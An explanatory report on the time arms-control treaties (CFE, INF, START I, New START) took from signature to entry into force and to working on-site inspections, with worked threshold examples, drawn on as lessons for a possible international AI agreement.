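# How long international treaties take to enter into force and to begin working inspections, and what this implies for an AI agreement

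## The steps from signature to working inspections

Treaties that limit weapons or pollution usually take effect some time after they are signed. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then seek approval at home, and the treaty becomes binding once enough of them have given formal consent. Inspections, if the treaty provides for them, usually begin later still. Some treaties have completed this sequence in months, others have taken decades, and a few have never finished it. The delay matters for any future agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that would rely on inspections, because companies and governments would go on developing AI while legislatures debated the text and inspectors trained.

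### Negotiation, signature and ratification

Diplomats negotiate on instructions from their governments, and the forum's rules can stop them early. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, decides only by consensus, which gives every member a veto. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), which draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, reports that the Conference's members have failed to agree even on a programme of work.

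Adoption fixes the treaty's wording. Two thirds of the states present and voting at a conference can adopt a text unless the participating states choose another rule, so a few objectors cannot always block it. For this reason, supporters of a treaty that stalls in Geneva increasingly take it to the United Nations General Assembly.

Signature comes next. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister may sign, as may a representative with written authority from one of them. Signature formally endorses the text but usually does not bind the state to it. However, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government can also decline to sign, as the Netherlands did, in Bennett's example, after contributing a great deal to the negotiations on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

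Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. The word covers two acts, which often causes confusion about dates. A parliament or other domestic authority approves the treaty, and the government then deposits a document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Only the deposit counts internationally. Either act may be delayed or never happen. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree, and signatories are generally not obliged to ratify by any deadline, or at all.

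Even after a treaty enters into force, it binds only the states that have consented to it. Aust (2007), in *Entry into force*, calls the opposite belief a common misconception "even among diplomats" and compares a treaty to a contract.

### The clause that sets the date

Each modern treaty contains a clause that sets when it enters into force, meaning when it becomes binding on the states that have consented. Two states usually exchange instruments of ratification, so the date depends on the slower of the two. For treaties with many parties, states send their instruments to a depositary instead. Most of these treaties set an entry-into-force threshold, which is the number of states, or the particular states, that must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

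The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) gives examples of each sort. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Some clauses name the states that must ratify, such as the 44 listed in the 1996 nuclear test ban. Others require the parties to account for a share of some total. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 parties, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

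Most clauses then add a fixed waiting period, commonly thirty days to twelve months, to give governments time to pass laws and the depositary time to notify everyone. A clause can also name a calendar date, usually with conditions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven ratifying parties accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Its drafters had not defined "estimated global consumption", so the depositary needed the parties to confirm that they had met the condition before it could announce entry into force.

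A treaty enters into force after a waiting period. If the treaty requires a threshold of k ratifications, the period starts on the date of the k-th ratification. If it requires ratification by named states, the period starts when the last of them ratifies.

Five states ratify a hypothetical treaty 6, 10, 14, 30 and 90 months after it opens for signature. The waiting period is 3 months.

| Ratifications required | Month of the deciding ratification | Month of entry into force |
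|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 (all) | 90 | 93 |

Requiring all five states to ratify instead of three adds more than six years, and one state accounts for most of that delay. Even if the first four had ratified within a week, entry into force would still have taken 93 months under a rule of unanimity. With a threshold of three, the date would be the same even if the fifth state never ratified.

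A share clause falls between the two. Suppose the five states account for 10, 15, 20, 15 and 40 per cent of whatever the treaty limits. If the clause requires 55 per cent, it is met at month 30, when the running total reaches 60, and the treaty enters into force at month 33. With a requirement of 65 per cent, the treaty would not enter into force until month 93, because the first four states account for only 60 per cent and the fifth must also ratify. In general, a state can block entry into force if its share is greater than 100 per cent minus the required share, even if the treaty does not name it.

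A low threshold lets willing states start sooner but does not make the others join sooner. At month 17 the invented treaty binds three states, and the state with 40 per cent of the activity stays outside until month 93, as it would under unanimity. Bennett gives two reasons why negotiators often want a higher threshold. Early members may bear heavy burdens that outsiders avoid, and a treaty may achieve little if most of the activity continues outside it. The second was a particular worry in the talks on the Arms Trade Treaty. The United Nations handbook makes a similar case for requiring particular categories of state, and accepts that doing so normally delays entry into force.

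### Provisional application

States can avoid some of this delay through provisional application, applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (opened for signature May 1969, in force January 1980) permits this if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. The arrangement is fragile because a state can normally end its own participation by giving notice. It is also rare. According to a report reproduced by the United Nations, it has been used for about 3 per cent of the treaties registered there since 1945.

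Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990 to limit tanks, armoured vehicles and other heavy weapons. The *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) put some parts of the treaty into effect at once, including the rules for its consultative group and sections on information exchange. The protocol initially ran for twelve months, and the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1992), records extensions of three months and then five, which carried it to July 1992.

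The full treaty would enter into force ten days after every party had ratified it. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and eight successor states took its place, bringing the number of parties to 29. By mid-June 1992, eleven of the 29 had still not deposited their ratifications, according to *The Last Crisis*, a Federation of American Scientists account of the treaty's final months before entry into force. The American negotiator, Ambassador Lynn Hansen, proposed applying the entire treaty provisionally. Government treaty lawyers in Washington rejected the idea outright, and Hansen needed approval from the president and key senators before he could put it to the other delegations. Persuading those delegations took about ten days.

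On 10 July all 29 states signed the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), which applied every provision of the treaty for 120 days from 17 July. Armenia deposited its ratification on 12 October, and Belarus and Kazakhstan followed on 30 October. The treaty entered into force on 9 November, with about five days of the provisional period left.

Sources disagree on when the treaty entered into force. The Federation of American Scientists uses 17 July. *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the entry published by the Dutch government as depositary, gives 17 July for provisional application and 9 November for entry into force, and a British minister's answer in Hansard (1992) agrees. The sources differ because the July agreement made 17 July the starting point for every deadline that the treaty tied to entry into force. The depositary's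 dates are the right ones for measuring legal delay.

Provisional application brought the full treaty into operation 115 days early. That was useful, though modest compared with the twenty months that had already passed, and it still needed the agreement of all 29 states. It worked partly because the last few had promised to ratify soon. A lower threshold would have saved more time, but the treaty would have started without Russia, where NATO members most wanted to inspect. If fifteen ratifications had been enough, France's deposit on 24 March 1992 would have brought the treaty into force on 3 April, seven months before the actual date. Russia did not deposit its ratification until 3 September.

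### Declarations, first inspection and full coverage

Once a treaty applies, each party declares what it holds and where. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state has 30 days to do this. A late, incomplete or outdated declaration delays every later step, because inspectors need something to check. A baseline inspection is the first check of what a state declared at the start of the treaty. Some treaties also allow a challenge inspection, which one party can demand if it suspects another of a violation.

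On 17 July 1992, the day the CFE Treaty began to apply provisionally, a Canadian team arrived in Russia to carry out the first NATO inspection under it. An American team landed in Moscow the next day, and the Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Inspection* describes its visit. The United States had given 36 hours' notice. Seven hours after landing, the team leader named the site, a tank depot at Buy, some 250 miles away. Soviet data from 1991 had listed no tanks there, but the Russian hosts now reported 996 and explained when the additional equipment had arrived and where it had come from. The inspectors split into three groups, counted everything twice and recorded 1,315 pieces of equipment in under 23 hours. Satellites had already shown that the old figures were wrong, but inspectors needed the right to enter the buildings to establish the correct ones.

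Full coverage, the point at which oversight reaches the main parties and the main kinds of site, requires far more than one visit to one depot. NATO members planned 251 baseline inspections in 120 days and coordinated their timetable so that their teams' visits would not conflict. American teams carried out 44 of their 45 inspections. Eastern teams used only 66 per cent of the inspections open to them at American sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*. Money and access were both obstacles. Many NATO governments declined to lead the teams that watched the destruction of weapons, largely because of the expense. At the end of the period, Ukraine and Belarus still defined a "declared site" narrowly, which restricted where inspectors could go. Coverage in November 1992 was therefore wide, but it had some gaps that the inspection counts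 alone do not show.

### What has to exist before inspectors can work

This quick start depended on preparation during the long wait for ratification. The CFE Treaty had no international inspectorate, so each state sent its own inspectors. The United States already had an agency with experience from an earlier arms treaty. Teams had also rehearsed. In January 1992, about a month after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian inspectors flew to Frankfurt for mock inspections in Germany.

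When a treaty relies on an international inspectorate, states have to build one. They often give this job to a preparatory commission, a temporary body that sets up the treaty's organisation before entry into force. The commission can draft rules and budgets, recruit staff and choose equipment, as the one for the chemical weapons ban did in the 1990s. Its members can delay the work by disagreeing over procedures or withholding money, and it may have to plan without knowing when, or whether, the treaty will take effect. Bennett warns that verification systems are often expensive and intrusive and "can take decades to establish".

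Governments may also need to pass implementing legislation, which is domestic law that lets a state carry out a treaty, for example by admitting inspectors to private sites. The CFE depots belonged to armed forces, which could be ordered to admit inspectors. With a privately owned factory or data centre, a government may have promised access that it has no legal power to grant. Ratification procedures and waiting periods give a legislature time to act but don't guarantee that it will.

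### Three intervals

Three measurements let us compare treaties with such different histories. *Time to entry into force* runs from opening for signature to entry into force. *Time to first inspection* runs from entry into force to the first inspection or equivalent check under the treaty. *Time to full coverage* runs from entry into force until oversight reaches the main parties and the main kinds of site. The third involves judgement about which parties and sites are the main ones.

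The CFE Treaty entered into force 721 days after signature, just under two years. The first inspection took place 115 days before entry into force, because provisional application let inspectors in before the treaty was formally binding. The baseline period ended within days of entry into force, so the time to full coverage was near zero, leaving aside the disputes about access.

Fixed definitions matter because officials choose their own start and end points. When the 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas received its sixtieth ratification, the United Nations quoted its Secretary-General as saying that it had gone from adoption to entry into force "in just over two years". By the dates in IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, the interval was 31 months, or almost 28 from opening for signature. Governments adopted the text on 19 June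 2023, after nearly two decades of talks, and opened it for signature on 20 September. The sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, and entry into force followed after a 120-day waiting period, on 17 January 2026.

The high seas agreement also shows that a treaty can take effect well before its institutions are ready. It had 83 parties on the day it took effect, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, but negotiators were still preparing the first meeting of its governing conference. The CFE Treaty had no central inspection body, yet inspectors were on their way to a Russian site on the first day. Founding an oversight body creates an office, a budget and perhaps a staff, but oversight starts when someone with a legal right of entry, or an equivalent means of checking, compares a state's declaration with what is actually there.

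## The INF Treaty: under seven months from signature to inspection

The American inspectors who counted equipment at Buy in 1992 worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, part of the Defense Department. The United States had created the agency in 1988 to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty). President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years.

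Most of the dates below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspection Agency and INF Treaty Chronology*.

| Date | Step | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1987 | Task force starts planning for inspections | −7 |
| 8 December 1987 | Signature | 0 |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders the creation of the inspection agency | 38 |
| 8 February 1988 | First 40 staff start work | 62 |
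| 9 March 1988 | Technical talks begin | 92 |
| 7 April 1988 | Mock inspections begin | 121 |
| 12 May 1988 | Governments settle disputes over inspection terms | 156 |
| 21 May 1988 | Exchange of corrected data | 165 |
| 27 May 1988 | US Senate approves the treaty | 171 |
| 1 June 1988 | Entry into force | 176 |
| 1 July 1988 | First inspections | 206 |
| 29 August 1988 | Baseline inspections finished | 265 |

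The treaty entered into force 176 days after signature, and the first inspection followed 30 days later. Under Article XI, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, each side could start inspecting 30 days after entry into force and had to finish the first round by day 90. The first month was for paperwork. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the two governments had one day to exchange the names of up to 200 inspectors, another 20 days to resolve objections to those names, and 30 days to issue visas. They also had to update their figures for every site.

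### Preparation before ratification

By the time the Senate voted, American officials had been preparing for almost six months. In late 1987 Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to form a small task force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Months, Intense Preparations* describes the guidelines Powell issued on 1 December, a week before the signing. They called for a new organisation to recruit and train inspectors, transport them, and escort the Soviet teams visiting American sites. Ten days before he sent the treaty to the Senate, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to set up the organisation.

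At first the agency existed only on paper, according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997). Its director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and 40 people joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington. Many had served in missile units or as military attachés in Moscow, and a large share of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history Harahan completed in 1993, gives early estimates that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Some experts expected the treaty to enter into force by 1 April, which would have left the new staff less than 90 days before the first inspections.

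The treaty's negotiators had deliberately left practical matters such as flight call signs and visas for later. American and Soviet officers worked through them at technical talks in Moscow, Washington and Vienna. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint U.S./Soviet Technical Talks* counts more than a hundred issues resolved, 46 of them at the first meeting. The officers agreed, for example, that an inspector could carry a notebook, a flashlight and a hand-held compass.

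The United States also had to decide how to transport Soviet inspectors. Once a Soviet team leader named a site, American escorts had nine hours to get the team there, and scheduled airline flights could not meet that deadline. Leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year, so in April the Air Force agreed to provide the flights.

Lajoie's top priority was rehearsal. American teams carried out mock inspections at all 31 American sites covered by the treaty, in the United States and five European countries. The inspectors spoke Russian and worked from the treaty's site diagrams, while base staff practised hosting them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, two of Lajoie's colonels had recommended a postponement, partly because several team chiefs were unavailable. Lajoie refused. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved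 the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on 30 March, and the full Senate might have followed within weeks. The agency's chronology dates the start of the exercise to 15 April, but the site-by-site schedule begins on 7 April, at Greenham Common in England, and ends on 9 June, so a few rehearsals took place after entry into force. The Soviet Union also held mock inspections.

### The disputes over inspection terms

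The technical talks also exposed disagreements about the treaty itself. Soviet officers read the rules on how large a container or building had to be before inspectors could examine it, and on how much access inspectors had within a site, more narrowly than the Americans did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote*. Senate Democrats supported the treaty almost unanimously but refused to open the floor debate until the two governments had settled these points. They also wanted a firm definition of a weapon-delivery vehicle, an assurance that the ban covered missiles carrying future kinds of weapon, and a commitment to modernise surveillance satellites. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, postponed the debate from 9 May to 11 May, then on 9 May put it off for at least another week, as the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact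 Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes* reported.

Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took up the disputes in Geneva. The agency's chronology dates their meeting to 10–11 May, which appears to be a day early. The State Department's *Editorial Note* places their first session on the afternoon of the 11th, and a British minister's answer in Hansard (1988) gives 11–12 May.

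On 12 May the two sides signed a document that settled nine points, most of them in America's favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags*. Inspectors could enter every building inside a site's boundary. If something remained unclear, the host had to photograph it on request. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists sets out a compromise on shipments leaving the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The Americans agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the launch canister of an SS-20, the mobile three-warhead missile that had prompted NATO to seek negotiations. In return, the Soviets promised that nothing between the sizes of the canister and the bare missile would leave the plant. A separate exchange of notes confirmed that the ban covered missiles carrying future weapons.

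Senate floor debate began on 16 May. Senators defeated ten attempts to change the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. On 27 May they approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 and required Reagan to obtain Soviet agreement that the new documents had the same force as the treaty. The Deseret News' *Supreme Soviet OKs Ratification of INF Treaty* reported that a senior official in Moscow had said the Soviet Union should not formally commit itself before the Senate did. The Presidium of the Soviet parliament approved the treaty the day after the Senate vote, so the American procedure effectively set the date.

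The disputes delayed the debate by about a week. The delay was worthwhile, because otherwise the same arguments would probably have broken out at Soviet bases in July, with an inspection team waiting outside a locked building. On 21 May, the two sides also exchanged corrections to the data, which changed missile counts at American depots, map coordinates for Soviet factories and the location of a Soviet site for destroying missiles. Without these corrections, inspectors could have mistaken clerical errors for violations.

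### The first inspections

On 1 July Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first American team, which included Lajoie, from Frankfurt to Moscow. Washington had given 16 hours' notice of the team's arrival, the minimum under the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. The team inspected an SS-20 base at Rechitsa. The same day, 72 Soviet inspectors landed in California.

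The treaty allowed each side 200 listed inspectors and up to ten on a team, and the agency had trained 20 teams, the most that 200 inspectors could fill. By 29 August, American teams had carried out 133 baseline inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, more than two a day, and Soviet teams had carried out 31 at American sites. Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites, while the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives 133, which matches the number of inspections. Together the two countries had declared 7,771 items, including 2,692 missiles.

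Over the first year, which ended on 31 May 1989, American inspectors carried out 244 inspections and watched the destruction of 945 missiles. Soviet inspectors carried out 96 inspections and watched the destruction of 324 missiles.

### Continuous monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

Negotiators devised continuous portal monitoring for missile factories, which baseline inspections did not cover. Resident inspectors checked what left a plant but could not go inside. Each side could keep up to 30 people at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. Americans arrived at Votkinsk, near the Urals, on 2 July 1988. Soviet inspectors began monitoring a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, on 5 July.

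The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. They differed most clearly inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages, the second measuring 2.87 metres, and the SS-25 had three, the second measuring 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors could choose eight missiles a year and look inside the open canisters. For the rest, the United States planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could image a missile inside a railcar.

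Until the equipment arrived, both sides relied on their eyes and measuring tapes. At Votkinsk the Americans spent much of the first year digging conduits and pouring concrete, and by June 1989 they were using cameras, traffic gates and infrared sensors. The X-ray scanner was still not in operation in February 1990, when Soviet officials objected over X-ray safety, the storage of the machine's magnetic tapes and its operating procedures. On 1 March they refused to let it scan a railcar carrying a missile. The railcar sat in a building at the American compound for eight days under constant watch, and then the Soviets removed it and sent out two more, also unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to the plant, and after five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The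 scanner became operational on 21 March 1990.

The time to full coverage depends on whether the scanner is counted. Within 89 days of entry into force, inspectors had checked every declared site outside the factories and were already at the gates of both monitored plants. But the American government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without the scanner, which started work 658 days after entry into force, or nearly 22 months. The 89-day figure is probably fairer, because inspectors could measure every missile-carrying railcar and look into some of the canisters, though it leaves out a long-lasting weakness at the plant where American negotiators most feared cheating.

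### Why it was fast, and how long the talks had taken

The treaty had only two parties, so it could not be delayed by a third state's decision on whether to ratify. But Soviet inspectors needed permission to enter Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, where American missiles were based. The United States signed an agreement with all five countries on 11 December 1987. Richter notes that it was subject to ratification in each country and took effect on the same day as the treaty. Slow ratification in any of the five could have caused problems, but this did not happen.

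Each side used its own inspectors, so nobody had to found an international organisation or agree on its budget. Reagan could create the US inspection agency by order, and the armed forces could lend it linguists and missile officers within weeks. The inspectors' task was also fairly simple. They counted and measured large objects at listed sites and compared the results with a declaration. The treaty avoided the harder problem of counting nuclear warheads, which each side removed before destroying the missiles.

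Both leaders wanted the treaty, and a summit in Moscow at the end of May gave the Senate a deadline. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) adds that both American parties wanted an agreement in an election year, although Democrats were reluctant to let Republicans take the credit. It also reports that negotiators had kept a group of senators involved throughout the talks. Political will was probably the most important factor, since the same two countries had discussed the same class of missiles for years without result.

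Preliminary talks began in autumn 1980. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, and talks did not resume until March 1985. American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspection in arms control talks for more than 30 years, according to Harahan. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of these missiles in principle only in October 1986, at the Reykjavik summit. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in November 1987 more than 95 per cent of the treaty was complete and inspection details were the remaining obstacle.

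The first inspection therefore came nearly eight years after talks began, and only about 7 per cent of that time fell after signature. It came about 21 months after Reykjavik. The 21-month figure is the more useful guide to how fast two governments can move once both have accepted inspection, but it doesn't show how long they will take to accept it.

### The end of the treaty

The two sides destroyed the last of the declared missiles in May 1991, and by then the agency was preparing for later treaties, including START I. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001. From 2014 the State Department reported every year that Russia was violating the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*), but American inspectors no longer had a right under the treaty to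 check. In December 2018 Russia rejected an inspection by the United States alone and said that any visits should take place in both countries (The Moscow Times, 2018). The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

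## START I and New START: ratification delays and gaps in inspection

The American inspection agency created for the INF Treaty waited much longer for its next nuclear treaty to take effect. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of talks. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It entered into force 1,223 days later, on 5 December 1994, and the first baseline inspections began 86 days after that. Its eventual successor, New START, took 303 days to enter into force and another 67 before its first inspection. START I took longer mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed.

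### Five parties instead of two

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In the *Lisbon Protocol* (1992), the four states took over the Soviet obligations under START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

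| Date | Step | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1991 | Signature | 0 |
| 23 May 1992 | Lisbon Protocol | 297 |
| 2 July 1992 | Kazakhstan's parliament approves START I | 337 |
| 1 October 1992 | US Senate approves | 428 |
| 4 November 1992 | Russia's parliament approves | 462 |
| 4 February 1993 | Belarus's parliament approves | 554 |
| 18 November 1993 | Ukraine's parliament approves, with conditions | 841 |
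| 3 February 1994 | Ukraine's parliament drops its main objection | 918 |
| 16 November 1994 | Ukraine's parliament agrees to join the NPT | 1,204 |
| 5 December 1994 | Entry into force | 1,223 |
| 1 March 1995 | Baseline inspections begin | 1,309 |

The American and Russian votes were over within 462 days of signing (Federation of American Scientists 1995; Sokov, *START I Treaty*). The other 761 days, or 62 per cent of the delay, came from the link to the NPT. Russia's parliament had told its government not to exchange ratification documents until the other three successor states had joined the NPT. Ukraine could therefore delay START I by staying out of the NPT.

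Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads and wanted security guarantees and compensation for giving them up. In November 1993 its parliament attached 13 conditions to its approval of START I and rejected the article of the Lisbon Protocol that committed Ukraine to joining the NPT. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel in return. The parliament then accepted the article but still refused to join the NPT, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START-1*. It agreed to join nine months later. At a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994, Ukraine handed over its NPT accession document and received security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain, as The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reported. The five parties brought START I into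 force the same day.

Washington and Moscow could in principle have dropped the link and started inspecting each other in early 1993. But they would have lost much of their leverage over the weapons in Ukraine, so the two-year delay was probably worth accepting. The delay also did less harm than its length suggests, since all four successor states were already deactivating and eliminating weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START I Entry Into Force* (1995).

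### Exhibitions and exchanges before entry into force

Much of the preparation for inspections could begin before ratification. On the day the treaty was signed, the two foreign ministers also signed a separate agreement on early exhibitions, which took effect at once. Each side had to display its missiles and bombers within 240 days, by 27 March 1992, and let teams of up to 15 inspectors measure them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that inspectors would need these checks to start accurate work promptly after entry into force. Other agreements covered exchanging site diagrams and the names of proposed inspectors.

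The exhibitions and the first data exchanges raised questions, which went to a joint commission in Geneva that held ten sessions before the treaty entered into force. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, the commission agreed in April 1993 on how inspectors could tell a training missile from a real one. A dummy Trident, for example, would have a hole at least 25 millimetres wide drilled through the casing of its first-stage motor. The commission also agreed on how to count the days in the treaty's deadlines.

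START I also used provisional application on a small scale. Each side had to give the other tapes of its telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, and the tapes needed special playback machines. A January 1993 agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements*, allowed the parties to supply and install some of these machines before the treaty was in force.

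By February 1995 the parties were exchanging telemetry and had updated their data. Americans were also monitoring a Ukrainian plant that had built SS-24 missiles, Brigadier General Gregory Govan, the inspection agency's director, told reporters (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1995). Monitors had been at the gate at Votkinsk since 1988 under the INF Treaty. Considerable monitoring therefore took place during the 1,309 days between signature and the first baseline inspection.

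### The baseline inspections of 1995

START I allowed baseline inspections between 45 and 165 days after entry into force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The inspections began on day 86 and lasted 120 days, so full coverage took about 206 days.

Govan's agency planned to visit 65 sites in the four successor states, whose inspectors would visit 36 in the United States. A week earlier, *START I Treaty Inspection Regime Opens* (Carey, 1995) had reported 71 and 38 sites, respectively. The 38 mistakenly included two airports where inspectors would land, as a reporter pointed out to Govan at the briefing.

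Rose Gottemoeller, who later led the American negotiators for New START, describes the first inspections in her article *New START*. American inspectors often stood knee-deep in snow for three or four hours while they and their Russian escorts discussed the finer points of procedure. Three years of commission meetings had evidently not settled these points.

The late start also delayed the next treaty. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, but in September 1994 the two governments were still waiting for START I to enter into force before proceeding with ratification. START II never entered into force, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) dates its abandonment to 2002. That year the two countries signed the much shorter Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own and relied on START I for verification.

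### New START in the Senate

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Obama sent it to the Senate on 13 May, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 14 votes to 4 on 16 September, 161 days after the signing. The full Senate did not vote until after the November elections.

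Democrats and their allies held 58 seats by then, so they needed at least nine Republicans to reach two thirds if everyone voted. Jon Kyl, a leading Republican negotiator, wanted more money for nuclear weapons and the laboratories that maintain them, and the administration promised about $85 billion over ten years. Other Republicans feared that the treaty would restrict missile defence. John McCain proposed an amendment to delete a passage in the preamble that linked offensive and defensive weapons. It would have forced Obama to renegotiate with Russia, and the Senate rejected it 59 to 37.

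On 22 December, 258 days after the treaty was signed, senators approved it by 71 votes to 26. Obama had to meet several of the conditions they attached before the treaty could enter into force. The Arms Control Association's *New START in Force; Missile Defense Looms* describes one of these, a pledge to seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons. He also had to certify that American monitoring was good enough and that he intended to modernise the nuclear forces. He could do all this without Russia's consent, so the conditions added little delay.

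Russia's leaders had said they would ratify in step with the Senate. The lower house approved the ratification law on 25 January 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010), and the upper house followed the next day. The two governments exchanged ratification documents in Munich on 5 February, 303 days after signing. About 85 per cent of the time between signing and entry into force had passed before the Senate voted.

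Inspectors were almost ready when New START entered into force. The two sides had exchanged site lists and diagrams in May 2010, according to a US fact sheet reposted by Defence IQ. The treaty gave them 60 days after entry into force for detailed planning, so inspections could begin on 6 April 2011. Two days later, the treaty's commission was still settling rules on inspectors' arrival times and cameras. The first American team reached Russia on 13 April, 67 days after entry into force, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

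New START had no initial round of baseline inspections. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and Russia had 35 sites open to inspection, half the number declared under START I. Even with no repeat visits, American teams would have needed nearly two years to see them all. Both sides used all 18 inspections in the first year, so one year is a fair estimate of the time needed to inspect every kind of site. Inspectors could manage with this slower start because they already knew most of the sites from START I.

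### Sixteen months without inspections

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and the first New START inspection took place 494 days later. Obama and Medvedev met in London on 1 April 2009 to launch the talks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. That left 248 days before START I expired, but the negotiations took 372, ending 124 days after the expiry. Ratification then took 303 days, and preparing for inspections took another 67. Even if the presidents had signed New START on the day START I expired, there would have been no inspections for about a year.

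The parties had two ways to avoid the gap in inspections. They could have extended START I by five years, but Russia wanted to end the American presence at Votkinsk and both governments preferred a new treaty. They could also have applied New START's inspection rules provisionally, but they did so only for some preparatory steps, such as exchanging site information.

During the gap each side relied on its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that these had always supplied most of the information. Each side could watch missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in port by satellite, but could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The START I ban on encrypting telemetry had also lapsed, along with the regular data exchanges, the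 last of which took place in July 2009, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

Russia had fewer imaging satellites than the United States, but it could learn a good deal from American budget documents and congressional hearings. The United States had no equivalent source on Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* notes that Russia first deployed its RS-24 mobile missile during the gap in inspections, and that American inspectors did not see one up close until an exhibition in March 2011.

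The sixteen-month gap in inspections was probably short enough to do little harm. Both sides had 15 years of inspection records to compare with their satellite images, and they had agreed to continue in the spirit of START I. Gottemoeller warned in 2010 that American knowledge would "substantially erode over time" if New START never took effect.

### How inspections stopped again

New START inspections ran for almost nine years, until the two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspectors had completed 328 inspections by then, and they never resumed. The data exchanges and notifications continued, and in February 2021 the parties extended the treaty by five years, two days before it was due to expire.

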